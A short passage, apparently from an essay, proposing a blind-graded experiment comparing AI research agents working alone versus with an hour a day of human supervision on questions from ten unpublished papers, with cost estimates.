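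Kirgis's method would be a good way to test this arrangement. The organizers could take ten unpublished papers and have an agent attempt each paper's question twice, once alone and once with a researcher who spends an hour a day choosing among its saved versions. The researcher should know the field but not the paper, and the original authors should grade both attempts without knowing which had human help. At $3,000 per attempt, running the models would cost $60,000, plus the experiments and the experts' time. If the supervised papers were clearly better, an hour of human judgement a day would be worth far more than extra computing, which the agents in Kirgis's first two experiments didn't use.
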